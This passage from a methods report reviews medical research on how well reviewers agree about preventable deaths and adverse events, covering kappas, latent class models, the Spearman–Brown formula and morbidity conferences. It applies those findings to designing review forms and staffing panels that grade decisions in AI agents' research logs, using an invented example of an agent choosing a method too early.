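Some forms also have reviewers judge whether a different course would have changed the result. Reviewers of deaths usually answer in words, from "definitely yes" to "definitely not", but they could give a percentage instead. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) compared the two scales on reviews in which physicians had used both. All the reviewers were trained and used a form derived from RAND's.

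| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 191 patients over 65 with respiratory complaints | 111 patients in seven veterans' hospitals |
| Reviewers | 22 hospital consultants | 13 practising hospital physicians |
| Reviews | 653 | 383 |
| Reviews that called the death probably or definitely preventable | 9% | 9% |
| Median estimate on the 0–100 scale | 10% | 5% |
| ICC of one review, five-point scale | 0.27 | 0.23 |
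| ICC of one review, 0–100 scale | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Variation in the percentages that the five-point answers explain | 76% | 73% |

The percentage scale was no more reliable than the five-point scale. On either scale, about three quarters of the variation in single verdicts came from the reviewer or from noise. Answers on the two scales matched well, and reviewers tended to move from "uncertain" to "probably yes" as their estimates passed 50%. Part of the match may be an artefact, because reviewers always answered the five-point question first and could fit the percentage to it. In three British reviews, the reviewer answered "definitely yes" but gave an estimate of 5% or less, probably after misreading the scale.

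Little of the disagreement comes from some reviewers being harsher than others. Differences in severity accounted for 7% to 17% of the variation, depending on the country and the scale. Another 58% to 71% was left over, either because reviewers reacted differently to particular cases or because the same reviewer would have answered differently on another day. Adjusting the scores of reviewers known to be harsh would therefore not help much.

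The noise also inflates the number of bad cases. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated that, without the noise, an average reviewer would rate fewer than 1% of deaths as probably or definitely preventable. When most deaths are not preventable, an isolated high estimate is more likely to be an error than a sign of a preventable death.

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues conclude that reviewers' percentages can at best rank cases and should not be added up to estimate the number of avoidable deaths. They would rather ask physicians how good the care was. Hutchinson and colleagues' ICC of 0.52 for that question seems to support them, although 77% of the British answers on preventability were "probably not" or "definitely not", and the ICC for preventability would tend to be low when cases differ so little.

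### What forms have and have not improved

Written reasons are the clearest gain. Hutchinson and colleagues' reviewers scored 21 deaths 3 or lower, and in 15 of them justified the score with an explicit clinical judgement, so the ward could see what to fix or dispute. Forms may also make reviewers commit to a judgement. According to the College's guidance, reviewers using an older form gave no clear judgement in more than 20% of 49 surgical deaths, while those using the newer Structured Judgement Review for 80 cardiac arrests showed no such reluctance. But these were different kinds of cases, and an advocate of the newer form made the comparison.

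Hutchinson and colleagues' reviewers, who could see which patients had died, found that care fell short for 18% of the patients who died and 20% of those who survived. This small difference is mildly reassuring about outcome bias, although the patients who died were probably sicker, and reviewers may have expected less for them.

Review forms have done less to improve agreement between reviewers. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues write that nearly all earlier studies of expert review found reliability as low as theirs, about 0.2 to 0.3. In a thesis, Te (2022) found moderate to high disagreement between clinicians reviewing the same notes and described the sources of that disagreement as unknown.

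Some published figures overstate how well reviewers agree. Tankel, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021), in *Consequences of the emergency response to COVID-19*, used the format on 522 deaths in the English city of Salford, and reviewers agreed 79% of the time on the six-point avoidability scale. They report kappas of 0.75 and 0.27 from the same scores. The higher one assumes that reviewers who guessed would use all six grades equally often. But 80% of the deaths were graded "definitely not avoidable", so the lower one better reflects how well reviewers can tell deaths apart.

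### A one-page form for a research log

A form for research logs can borrow the parts that worked. The draft below covers one decision, and the reviewer fills it in from top to bottom. The facts come before any verdict, as in the forms descended from RAND's. The main verdict is a score for the decision, with grades that don't mention the result:

- 6: no better option was open
- 5: a good choice with minor faults
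- 4: acceptable, though a better option was open
- 3: many competent researchers would have chosen differently
- 2: most would have chosen differently, for a serious reason
- 1: no competent researcher would have made this choice

A reviewer who can't answer a question on the form writes "cannot judge". Hogan's manual has the same rule, and reviewers using it must not guess when the record lacks detail.

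The reviewer enters the percentage on its own line. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' objection to percentages is strongest for deaths, where nobody can go back and treat the patient differently. In research, someone can often run the rejected option, so the reviewer names that option and a result that an experiment could check. The reviewer also records confidence separately, because "uncertain" on the five-point scale for deaths could mean either that the chance was about even or that the reviewer had no idea.

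In the invented example, an agent compares three ways of choosing training data for a small language model. It trains one model with each method and tests all three on the same 500 maths questions. The models trained with methods A, B and C get 300, 308 and 299 right, respectively. In hour 31 of a 120-hour schedule, the agent calls method B "the clear winner", drops A and C, and plans the rest of its paper around B. Times in the form are hours and minutes from the start of the run.

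| Item | What the reviewer writes | Entry for the invented decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | One sentence, with its time | At 31:05 the agent dropped methods A and C and kept B. |
| Facts known | Results, time and money at that moment, from the outputs, and anything an easy check would have shown | One training run per method; 300, 308 and 299 of 500 correct (test outputs, 26:40 to 30:52). 89 hours and $2,100 left (budget check, 31:01). A run costs $40 and two hours. Easy check: with 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and B leads by 1.6. |
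| Options open | Options in the log, then the reviewer's own, marked as additions | Keep B. Train each method twice more, as the agent had planned (plan, 02:10). Added: carry A and B forward and choose later. |
| What a competent researcher would do | The choice at that moment and with that budget, and whether competent people could differ | Train each method twice more, for $240 and 12 hours of computing, and write the background section meanwhile. A few would keep B to save time. |
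| Score | 1 to 6, or "cannot judge" | 2 |
| Chance that another choice would have done better | A percentage, for a named option and a result that someone could check | 55% that three runs per method would have put A or C ahead of B. |
| Confidence in the score | Low, medium or high, and what would change it | High. The score would rise if the paper's main claim did not depend on which method is best. |
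| Reasons | The main points for and against, each with its place in the log | Against: "clear winner" (31:05) rests on eight questions out of 500 (30:52). The agent gave no reason for skipping its planned repeats (02:10). For: it used the same questions for every method (test script, 20:15). |

The 55% is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that A or C was the best method. That chance would be two in three if the methods' scores carried no information, and B's small lead lowers it a little. The review score also depends on how much it would have cost to find out which method was best. The repeats would have cost $240 of the remaining $2,100. If they had cost $2,000, the same choice with the same 55% might deserve a 4.

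A second reviewer might give a 4, reasoning that the paper is about whether choosing the data helps at all and that any of the three methods would be good enough for that. The two scores would be far apart, and readers couldn't tell why from the scores alone. The line on what a competent researcher would do shows that the reviewers read the statistics the same way but disagree about what the paper needs.

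Reviewers who fill in one form per decision can still miss faults that build up slowly, like those in the warfarin case. A cover sheet for the whole run could therefore follow Structured Judgement Review, with a comment and a score for each phase: choosing the question, early tests, main experiments, analysis and writing. Agents often go back to an earlier phase, so the reviewer should note which hours of the run belong to each phase.

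Organisers should test the form's wording before using it. Tankel and colleagues ran two pilot rounds on 50 records. Hutchinson and colleagues trained their reviewers for a full day, which ended with everyone judging the same set of notes and comparing results. For logs, the organiser could have all the reviewers fill in the form for the same five decisions. If reviewers describe a decision in similar words but score it 2 and 4, the organiser should rewrite the grade definitions. If they list different facts, the organiser should fix the packet first.

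## How many reviewers a judgment needs

Two reviewers who fill in the same form can still give the same decision a 2 and a 4. Asking a third person adds little information if each score mostly reflects the person who gave it. The number of reviews a verdict needs depends on how closely reviewers agree, which hospitals have measured many times.

### Agreement in medicine

Strahl and colleagues cite two summaries of the older research. In 1992 Goldman pooled studies in which doctors judged each other's care and found an average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when ratings are close, of 0.31. Lilford and colleagues later reviewed 26 papers in which two or three raters judged the same records, and found mean kappas from 0.32 to 0.70. These figures may overstate agreement, because researchers are probably more willing to publish good agreement than bad.

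In several studies, reviewers judged separately whether care harmed the patient and whether anyone was at fault. Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert (2002) obtained three independent reviews of each of 500 hospital records from Utah and Colorado. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had a Dutch hospital's committee judge 50 deaths a second time without seeing its first verdicts. *Estimating the incidence of adverse events in Portuguese hospitals* reports how far doctors agreed in three hospitals. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies in *Ranking hospitals based on preventable hospital death rates*. The table also includes the second team in the Harvard study.

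| Source | Design and sample | Kappa: did care cause harm? | Kappa: was care at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman | Pooled earlier studies | | 0.31 (quality of care) |
| Lilford and colleagues | 26 papers, two or three raters | | 0.32 to 0.70 (quality of care) |
| Harvard study | Two teams, 318 records | 0.61 | 0.24 (negligence) |
| Thomas and colleagues | Three reviews of 500 records | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.19 to 0.23 (negligence) |
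| *Estimating the incidence of adverse events in Portuguese hospitals* | Doctors in three hospitals | 0.78 | 0.58 (preventability) |
| Klein and colleagues | One committee, 50 deaths judged twice | 0.64 | 0.32 (preventability) |
| Manaseki-Holland and colleagues | 23 studies, 1985 to 2017 | 0.21 to 0.76 | 0.10 to 0.50 (preventability of a death) |

In every study that covered both questions, reviewers agreed more on whether harm occurred than on whether it was preventable or negligent. Part of the gap may come from kappa, which falls when one answer is rare, as negligence is. But rarity can't explain the Dutch result, because the committee called 17 of the 23 harms it judged twice preventable in the first round and 11 in the second. Klein and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition of "preventable".

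The second question is also harder. A reviewer has to work out what happened to decide whether care caused an injury, but must also imagine different care, and decide how good it ought to have been, to judge whether the injury was avoidable. Whether an agent dropped a hypothesis too early is a question of the second kind, so anyone planning a log review should expect agreement nearer 0.3 than 0.6.

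### Thirty physicians and 319 cases

A comparison of two or three reviewers can't show how widely a whole profession differs. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 American and Canadian physicians read the same 319 case reports. The reports came from a study of patients discharged from 11 Ontario hospitals, and each described a new or worsening problem. After standard training, the physicians rated how strongly the evidence pointed to medical care as the cause, using the Harvard study's six-point scale. A rating of 4 or more again counted as an adverse event.

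On the easier question of whether care caused the harm, the median kappa across all pairs of physicians was 0.26, with a range of −0.07 to 0.62. One physician flagged 22 cases and another flagged 218. All 30 physicians agreed on only seven cases, which none of them flagged. The most flags any case got was 28.

The physicians worked in different institutions and had no chance to confer. Forster and colleagues suspect that earlier studies got better agreement because they recruited reviewers with similar habits. Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues (2016), in *Measurement of patient safety*, found higher agreement in studies with at most five reviewers, which fits this explanation. They also found no study that had checked whether record review gives correct answers, so reviewers in a small group that agrees well may be making the same mistakes.

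### How much a flag is worth

Nobody knows which of the 319 problems medical care caused. To estimate reviewers' accuracy anyway, Forster and colleagues used a latent class model, which assumes that there are two hidden kinds of case, real adverse events and the rest. Each reviewer has one probability of flagging a real event (the sensitivity) and another of passing any other case (the specificity). The model also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent within each kind of case. A computer searches for the share of real events and the accuracy figures that best reproduce the observed pattern of flags. This works because some cases are nearly clear from the number of flags alone, and each reviewer's answers on those cases give some evidence of their accuracy on the rest.

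The average reviewer had an estimated sensitivity of 0.64 and specificity of 0.83. The paper gives the estimated share of real adverse events as 47.6% in one place and 46.4% in another, a difference that has almost no effect on what follows.

With these figures, a flag is about 3.8 times as likely when the event is real as when it is not (0.64 / 0.17), and a pass is about 0.43 times as likely (0.36 / 0.83). Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is real are the starting odds multiplied by the factor for each reviewer's answer. At a prevalence of 47.6%, the starting odds are 0.476 / 0.524, or 0.91. Three flags multiply them by about 53, which gives odds of 48 to 1, or a probability of 98%. If only 5% of cases are real, the starting odds are 0.053, three flags raise them to 2.8, and the probability is 74%.

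| Flags from three reviewers | Chance the fault is real if 47.6% of cases have one | Chance the fault is real if 5% have one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 74% |
| 2 | 85% | 24% |
| 1 | 39% | 4% |
| 0 | 7% | 0.4% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 decision points are bad. On average, all three reviewers flag 13 of the 50 bad ones and about 5 of the 950 sound ones, so roughly a quarter of the unanimous verdicts are wrong. To be 95% sure that a flagged decision is bad at this prevalence, the organiser would need five flags out of five. Requiring unanimity produces a short, fairly trustworthy list that leaves out most of the bad decisions, since three average reviewers all flag only 26% of them and five all flag only 11%.

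The model's weak point is its assumption that reviewers decide independently. If they did, and cases came in only two kinds, fewer than one of the 319 cases should have received no flags from the 30 physicians, but seven received none. Some cases must be easier than others, which a model with two kinds of case can't represent. The model also gives a 99% probability that a case is a real event when 14 of 30 reviewers flag it, because it expects about 19 flags for a real event and about 5 for any other case. With such an even split, it seems at least as likely that the case is ambiguous. Forster and colleagues note that medical care often contributes to a bad outcome by degrees, which a yes-or-no question hides. Research decisions are similar, so the 98% and 74% are best read as upper limits.

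### Averaging scores

For scores on a scale, a formula named after Spearman and Brown gives the reliability of an average.

Suppose each score is the decision's real quality plus the reviewer's error. Let *V* be the variance of real quality across decisions and *E* the variance of one reviewer's error. The reliability of a single review, *r*, is the share of variance that comes from real differences:

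*r* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

If *k* reviewers score the same decision and their errors are independent, averaging leaves *V* unchanged and shrinks the error variance to *E*/*k*. The reliability of the average, *R*, is then

*R* = *V* / (*V* + *E*/*k*)

Dividing the top and bottom by *V* + *E* turns this into an expression that needs only *r* and *k*:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Solved for the number of reviewers, it becomes

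*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

With *r* = 0.35 and a target reliability of 0.8, *k* is 0.52 / 0.07 = 7.4, which rounds up to eight reviewers. For a target of 0.9, *k* is 0.585 / 0.035 = 16.7, which rounds up to 17. At a reliability of 0.8, the error variance is still a quarter of the real variance, so the typical error in an average score is half as large as the typical difference between decisions.

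| Reliability of one review | Reviews needed for 0.7 | Reviews needed for 0.8 | Reviews needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

In their 2019 review, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues concluded that with a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of one death before relying on the verdict for a high-stakes decision, such as imposing sanctions. The formula gives 8 for a reliability of 0.8 and 17 for 0.9. To tell hospitals apart, they recommend fewer reviews per case but many cases, with 200 to 300 reviews per hospital. That estimate rests on the one study they could reanalyse for differences between hospitals.

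The formula is also a useful check on published figures. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, had four physicians rate each of 480 deaths from 0 (not preventable) to 100 (completely preventable). They report a reliability of 0.14 for one reviewer and 0.68 for the average of four. But if one reviewer has a reliability of 0.14, the formula predicts 4 × 0.14 / (1 + 3 × 0.14), or 0.39, for four. For the average of four to reach 0.68, a single review would need a reliability of about 0.35.

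The two numbers could both be right if the first counted differences in severity between reviewers as error and the second left them out. But severity would have to account for about 60% of the variation in ratings to explain the gap, and in the British and American reviews of deaths it accounted for 7% to 17%. An error in one of the figures seems more likely, though the paper doesn't show which is wrong. A cautious planner would use 0.14 and 0.39. At 0.14, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require 25 reviewers per death.

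These physicians flagged deaths less readily than Forster's, and four out of five of their ratings were zero. In the latent class model that Kobewka and colleagues fitted, a single reviewer flagged only 25% of the possibly preventable deaths but passed 99.4% of the others. A flag from such a reviewer is therefore fairly strong evidence (79% of flagged deaths belonged in the possibly preventable group), while a pass is weak evidence. The organiser of such a panel should follow up every flag. With reviewers like Forster's average physician, who flags 17% of sound cases, that would waste most of the effort. But the estimates for Kobewka's reviewers are very uncertain, and the plausible range for the 99.4% starts at 55%.

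Extra reviewers don't remove a bias that they all share, such as outcome bias.

### Choosing and training reviewers

Better reviewers would reduce the number needed, and selecting them should help a lot because Forster's physicians differed so much. The reviewers in the table come from the paper's list of individual results. The last column is the chance that a reviewer flags a real event divided by the chance that they flag any other case.

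| Reviewer | Cases flagged, of 319 | Sensitivity | Specificity | What a flag does to the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 22 | 0.06 | 0.92 | × 0.7 |
| No. 8 | 86 | 0.31 | 0.77 | × 1.3 |
| No. 19 | 93 | 0.58 | 0.96 | × 14 |
| No. 12 | 134 | 0.83 | 0.94 | × 14 |
| No. 28 | 190 | 0.71 | 0.50 | × 1.4 |

Reviewers 8 and 19 flagged nearly the same number of cases, but a flag from reviewer 8 is almost worthless as evidence of a fault, while one from reviewer 19 is strong evidence. If 5% of cases have a fault, three flags from reviewers like reviewer 12 would make a fault 99% likely, compared with 74% for three flags from average reviewers.

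The organiser can't pick such people from their CVs. Years since medical school, chart review experience, involvement in lawsuits and opinions about patient safety did not predict how severely a physician rated. Te also found that reviewers' attitudes did not explain their disagreement. Forster and colleagues suggest testing candidates on a training set of cases instead. But "accuracy" in their model means agreement with the pattern of everyone's ratings, so such a test could exclude the one reviewer who sees a fault that the others miss. The best scorers will also do somewhat worse on new cases, because some of their advantage was luck. For research logs, an organiser could avoid excluding a reviewer for seeing what others miss by using test cases with a known answer, such as a decision that rests on a bug someone planted in the code.

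The evidence for training reviewers is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-day course for physicians who review reports for the German pension insurance, with set materials, worked exercises and group discussion of example ratings. After the course, 26 new reviewers each graded three reports, and their agreement on whether a report's reasoning held together had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39. Another 19 physicians had earlier taken a looser two-day course, and their kappa on three reports was 0.12.

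The difference could have been chance (p = 0.2), and the physicians were not randomly assigned to the courses. The 19 physicians from the looser course also reached a Kendall's W of 0.39 on the same question when they later graded 20 more reports, which is another reason for doubt. Practice may have helped them as much as the longer course helped the others, or three reports may be too few to tell.

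If a training course raised the reliability of one review from 0.35 to 0.50, the number of reviewers needed to reach 0.8 would fall from eight to four. Training is therefore worth trying even on thin evidence, provided that someone measures agreement before and after. In their reporting guideline, Griffey and colleagues ask researchers to state what standard reviewers had to meet before they worked alone. One of their examples is a Dutch programme whose nurses took a reliability test at the end of training. After a month, the reviewers met again to go over problems, and everyone received a running list of answered questions. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* describes a similar programme for 67 doctors, all experienced generalists. An expert also discussed every possibly avoidable death with the reviewer.

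### Noise and different standards

Two reviewers can disagree because at least one of them is inconsistent and would have given a different score on another day. They can also disagree because they hold steady but different views. For example, one may think any claim needs at least three runs per method, while the other thinks one run is enough for choosing a direction. To separate these causes, the same reviewer has to rate the same work again, since comparing the two reviewers' scores isn't enough.

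A score has three parts: the decision's quality, the reviewer's lasting view (his or her overall severity and opinions about this kind of decision), and noise. Two reviewers' scores of the same decision share only the first part, while two scores by the same reviewer, weeks apart, share the first two. Suppose the correlation is 0.35 between different reviewers' scores and 0.70 between a reviewer's own two scores. Then 35% of the variation in scores comes from the decisions, 35% (0.70 − 0.35) from lasting differences between reviewers, and 30% from noise.

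Klein and colleagues have both kinds of comparison. The committee made the final judgment each time, but one member studied each record and presented it. The same member did this in both rounds for some records but not for others.

| | Kappa: did care cause harm? | Kappa: was it preventable? | Same verdict on preventability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same member presented both times (31 records) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 10 of 12 harms |
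| Different member presented (19 records) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 5 of 11 harms |

The counts in the last column are reconstructed. For the same presenter, the paper reports 57% agreement on preventability and a kappa of 0.64, which can't both be right because kappa never exceeds raw agreement. The paper's other totals and tests fit 10 agreements in 12, or 83%, which gives a kappa of 0.64.

Who presented the case made no difference to judgments of whether harm occurred. On preventability, members were consistent with themselves but agreed with each other no better than chance, as you would expect if they applied different standards. This is only weak evidence, because one group had 12 cases and the other had 11. The member may also have remembered the case, although the records were at least a year or so old.

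*Profiling Quality of Care*, an American study from 2004, shows where standards differ most. Physicians used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate the care of patients with four kinds of condition.

| Condition | Variation from differences between patients' care | From reviewers' severity | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 46% | 9% | 44% |
| Diabetes | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| Chronic lung disease | 26% | 30% | 44% |
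| Acute illness | 16% | 20% | 64% |

A single review was moderately reliable for high blood pressure and diabetes, where research has established what good care is. It was much less reliable for lung disease and short illnesses, where the evidence is thinner. Reviews of research decisions probably vary in reliability in the same way. Most machine-learning researchers could agree on how large an effect a test of 30 examples can detect, but fewer would agree on whether a negative result should end a line of work. An organiser might therefore need three reviewers for the first question and ten for the second.

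The two causes need different remedies. More careful reading, a clearer packet and more reviews all reduce noise. If the same reviewer rereads a decision many times, the noise averages out but the effect of that reviewer's own standard remains. In the example with correlations of 0.35 and 0.70, one person could not raise the reliability above 0.35 / 0.70, or 0.5, however often they reread the decision, whereas three people who each read it once would reach 0.62. When reviewers apply different standards, the organiser can write a rule that settles the dispute, or report the split. Averaging works poorly if half the reviewers say 2 and half say 5, because nobody thinks the decision deserves 3.5.

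Reviewers' standards sometimes vary with their profession. In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), researchers randomly assigned 180 charts of frail older patients to two geriatricians, two nurse practitioners, or one of each. Individual reviewers and the two professions each had consistent biases. Reviewers also found it hard to tell good management of a patient from bad. Five ratings of the patients' outcomes had a reliability above 0.40, but no rating of the care process did. The paper recommends adjusting for known biases, averaging several reviewers' scores and relying more on outcomes. Relying more on outcomes would defeat the purpose of a review meant to grade decisions. A log review with both statisticians and machine-learning engineers on the panel should record each reviewer's profession and assign every decision to reviewers from both professions.

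To measure noise, each reviewer can score about five decisions again several weeks later, mixed in with new ones. Each packet should be the same as before, with no sign that the reviewer has already seen it.

### A yardstick from conference reviewing

Medicine may be a poor guide to how much researchers agree about research. The NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees reviewed the same papers, are a closer test. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

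Together these two figures imply a kappa. If the committees disagreed on 50 of 200 papers and each accepted half of those 50, then each accepted 25 papers that the other rejected. If those 25 were half of what each committee accepted, each accepted 50 papers, and 25 papers were accepted by both.

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 25 | 25 |
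| First committee rejects | 25 | 125 |

The committees agree on 75% of papers. Chance alone would give 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5%, so kappa is 0.125 / 0.375, or 0.33. That is close to Goldman's 0.31 for doctors, even though each verdict here comes from a whole committee. If each committee's decision rested on three reviews, the Spearman–Brown formula would give a kappa of about 0.14 for a single reviewer.

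Log reviewers may agree more than NeurIPS reviewers do, for two reasons. A conference with limited places must set a cutoff among many papers of similar merit, so small differences in opinion change which papers get in, whereas a log reviewer scores a decision from 1 to 6 with no cutoff. Judging one decision is also a narrower question than whether a whole paper deserves to appear. Peng and colleagues' practitioners agreed much more than NeurIPS reviewers on single decisions, though they had a written rulebook. For research decisions, a single-review reliability of 0.35 is a reasonable starting guess, though somewhat higher than the NeurIPS results would suggest.

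### Staffing a review of 50 decisions

Suppose a laboratory wants a verdict on each of 50 decision points, and reading a packet and filling in the form takes 45 minutes. To reach a reliability of 0.8 on every score, the cost depends heavily on how reliable one review is:

| Reliability of one review | Reviews per decision | Reviews in all | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 800 | 600 |
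| 0.35 | 8 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 200 | 150 |

The laboratory can begin with three reviews of each decision and add more only where the reviewers disagree, because eight reviews of a decision that everyone thinks is fine are mostly wasted. Suppose 10 of the 50 decisions are bad and the reviewers are as accurate as Forster's average physician. After the first 150 reviews, the laboratory can expect the following results.

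| Flags, of 3 | Decisions | Bad decisions among them | Chance that each is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 2 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 61% |
| 1 | 16.5 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 0 | 23.3 | 0.5 | 2% |

The 24 or so decisions with one or two flags each go to three new reviewers, who don't see the earlier verdicts. That takes about 72 more reviews. A decision with at least four flags out of six is then at least 90% likely to be bad. The laboratory would call about seven decisions bad, and would be right about six or so of them. Another four would have three flags out of six. Each of these is close to 50% likely to be bad, so they are good candidates for a meeting. One or two bad decisions would go unnoticed.

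This plan takes 222 reviews, or about 167 hours. Each disputed decision gets six scores, and their average has a reliability of 0.76 if a single review has a reliability of 0.35. With ten reviewers, each person reads about 22 packets, rereads five of them later to measure noise, and spends a day in training, which takes roughly 28 hours per person. The organiser should assign decisions at random so that one severe reviewer doesn't get all of one agent's decisions.

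Both the share of bad decisions and the reviewers' accuracy are guesses. If only two or three of the 50 decisions are bad, a unanimous verdict of "bad" from the first three reviewers is about 74% likely to be right, so those decisions need a second round too. The organiser can improve the guesses with little extra work by having all ten reviewers score the same few decisions on the training day, which also shows who is far more severe than the rest. So few decisions give only a rough estimate of reliability, so it is worth recalculating after the first 150 reviews. If reliability is then nearer 0.2 than 0.35, the reviewers probably don't share an idea of what the grades mean, and rewriting the definitions will take less work than another 400 reviews.

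## Reviewing cases in a meeting

When six reviewers split evenly on whether to flag a decision, a natural next step is to have them discuss it. Hospitals have discussed deaths and complications this way for about ninety years, in morbidity and mortality conferences. The record of these conferences suggests that they are better for finding things to fix than for agreeing on a score.

### From public shaming to discussion among peers

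In the early 1900s Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital, argued that hospitals should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and then ask, "If not, why not?" (quoted by the Society of Hospital Medicine). In 1911 he opened a 12-bed hospital run on this principle, which treated 337 patients. According to *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (Russell, 2025), Codman published their results in 1918, including 123 adverse outcomes.

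Codman sorted errors by cause, such as lack of skill or knowledge, poor judgment, and faulty diagnosis. He kept separate headings for the patient's disease, refusal of treatment, and "the calamities of surgery", which no surgeon could control, so a bad result did not automatically count as an error. He also wrote up his own mistakes (Hektoen International, 2024).

Codman's colleagues turned on him because of how he made his case. At a public meeting in January 1915, he showed a cartoon of Boston's doctors getting rich on the golden eggs of a goose with its head in the sand. The audience booed, and the local medical society asked him to step down as chair of its surgical section. Russell thinks Codman naively believed that shaming poor surgeons in public would improve care.

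In 1935 anaesthetists in Philadelphia set up a committee where an anaesthetist involved in a death could volunteer to present the case, and colleagues discussed how to manage similar cases better. Some people still feared that the audience would think badly of those whose cases came up. American training programmes for hospital doctors have had to hold conferences of this kind since 1983.

### How a modern conference runs

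*Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (Orlander and Fincke, 2003) reports a survey of American training programmes in internal medicine. Ninety percent of the programmes held morbidity and mortality conferences, most of them monthly, and usually discussed three patients or fewer. They chose cases mainly for unexpected bad outcomes or teaching value.

A conference that starts from bad outcomes misses errors that did no harm, as does a chart review that starts from them. Bernstein (2016), an orthopaedic surgeon, notes that a colleague could omit protection against blood clots many times before a patient developed a clot and the error was discussed. A surgical department in Leiden therefore reviews every patient it discharged in the past week, including those who did well. De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023), in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, describe this practice at their own hospital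 and say it also lets the team reinforce what it did right.

Doctors at a Canadian teaching hospital developed the Ottawa model, which sets rules for each stage. EMOttawa's *The Ottawa M&M Model* (2018) is the guide for people who run it. Presenters bring a case of their own, because charts rarely record what a doctor was thinking or how busy the clinic was. The case should be common, preventable and instructive. The preventability rule is awkward because someone has to judge before the meeting whether a case was preventable, and doctors often disagree about that.

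A 30-minute case has three equal parts: what happened, the presenter's analysis, and open discussion. In the analysis, the presenter looks for errors in thinking, such as accepting a diagnosis before verifying it, and for problems in the working conditions, such as faulty equipment or a poor handover between shifts. A facilitator keeps time, steers the group away from blame, and collects "bottom lines", short statements of what to change. The guide warns against concluding that everyone should try harder. Afterwards the facilitator takes the bottom lines to a committee that can act on them.

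### What observers saw

Conferences often fall short of this. In a study by Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues, *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), trained physicians observed 332 case presentations at four American academic hospitals in 2000 and 2001.

| | Internal medicine (100 cases) | Surgery (232 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
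| Time in audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| Time listening to invited speakers | 43.1% | 0% |
| Cases with an adverse event | 37% | 72% |
| Cases in which an error caused an adverse event | 18% | 42% |
| Such errors that the group discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Errors that the group traced to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |

Internal medicine meetings spent three times as long on each case as surgery meetings, but judging by the percentages, the audience talked for only about five minutes per case, compared with four in surgery. Most of the extra time went to lecturing. In both departments, leaders seldom said outright that they were discussing an error and seldom admitted one of their own, so trainees had few examples of how to do either. In a news story from UCSF (2003), one commentator said that the conferences had since made many of the changes the researchers wanted.

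A set format can change what people talk about. Kwok, Calder and colleagues (2016), in *Implementation of a structured hospital-wide morbidity and mortality rounds model*, introduced the Ottawa model in 24 clinical groups with 1,584 physicians. In online surveys, the share of participants reporting discussion of errors in thinking rose from 37% to 55%, and the share reporting discussion of problems in working conditions rose from 42% to 62%. The groups' median score for meeting quality rose from 12 to 20 out of 24. But the researchers built that score from the elements of their own model, so the increase mostly shows that the groups followed the model.

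The count of actions is more convincing. The new meetings led directly to 45 action items, while the old ones had led to none. Each group was compared only with its own past, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the increase. It is harder to tell whether the meetings help patients. De Vos and colleagues find no definitive evidence that the conferences achieve their aims, partly because nobody can separate a meeting's effect on complications from the effects of everything else a hospital does.

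### What discussion does to scores

Many organisations settle disputed scores by discussion, and the guide by Dubois and colleagues lists discussion as one way to combine readers' ratings of agents' logs. An American study tested whether discussion makes scores more reliable. Thirteen physicians wrote 741 reviews of 95 hospital records of patients with a severe complication, such as kidney failure or a dangerous potassium level. They rated each record alone, discussed it in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies, and rated it again.

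| Reliability of ratings | Same pair, before discussion | Same pair, after | Different pairs, before | Different pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did medical care cause the problem? | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| How good was the care overall? | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Physicians who discussed a record in pairs agreed with their partners much more afterward. Agreement between physicians from different pairs who had discussed the same record barely improved. If the disagreements had come mainly from facts that one partner overlooked, discussion should have brought different pairs closer together too.

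Discussion can bring the reviewers in each group into agreement while moving the groups' scores apart. Suppose two pairs of reviewers score the same choice by an agent. In each pair, one reviewer gives it a 2 because the agent skipped repeat runs, and the other gives it a 4 because the repeats hardly mattered, so both pairs average 3. After they talk, the stricter reviewer prevails in one pair and both settle on 2, while the more lenient reviewer prevails in the other and both settle on 4.

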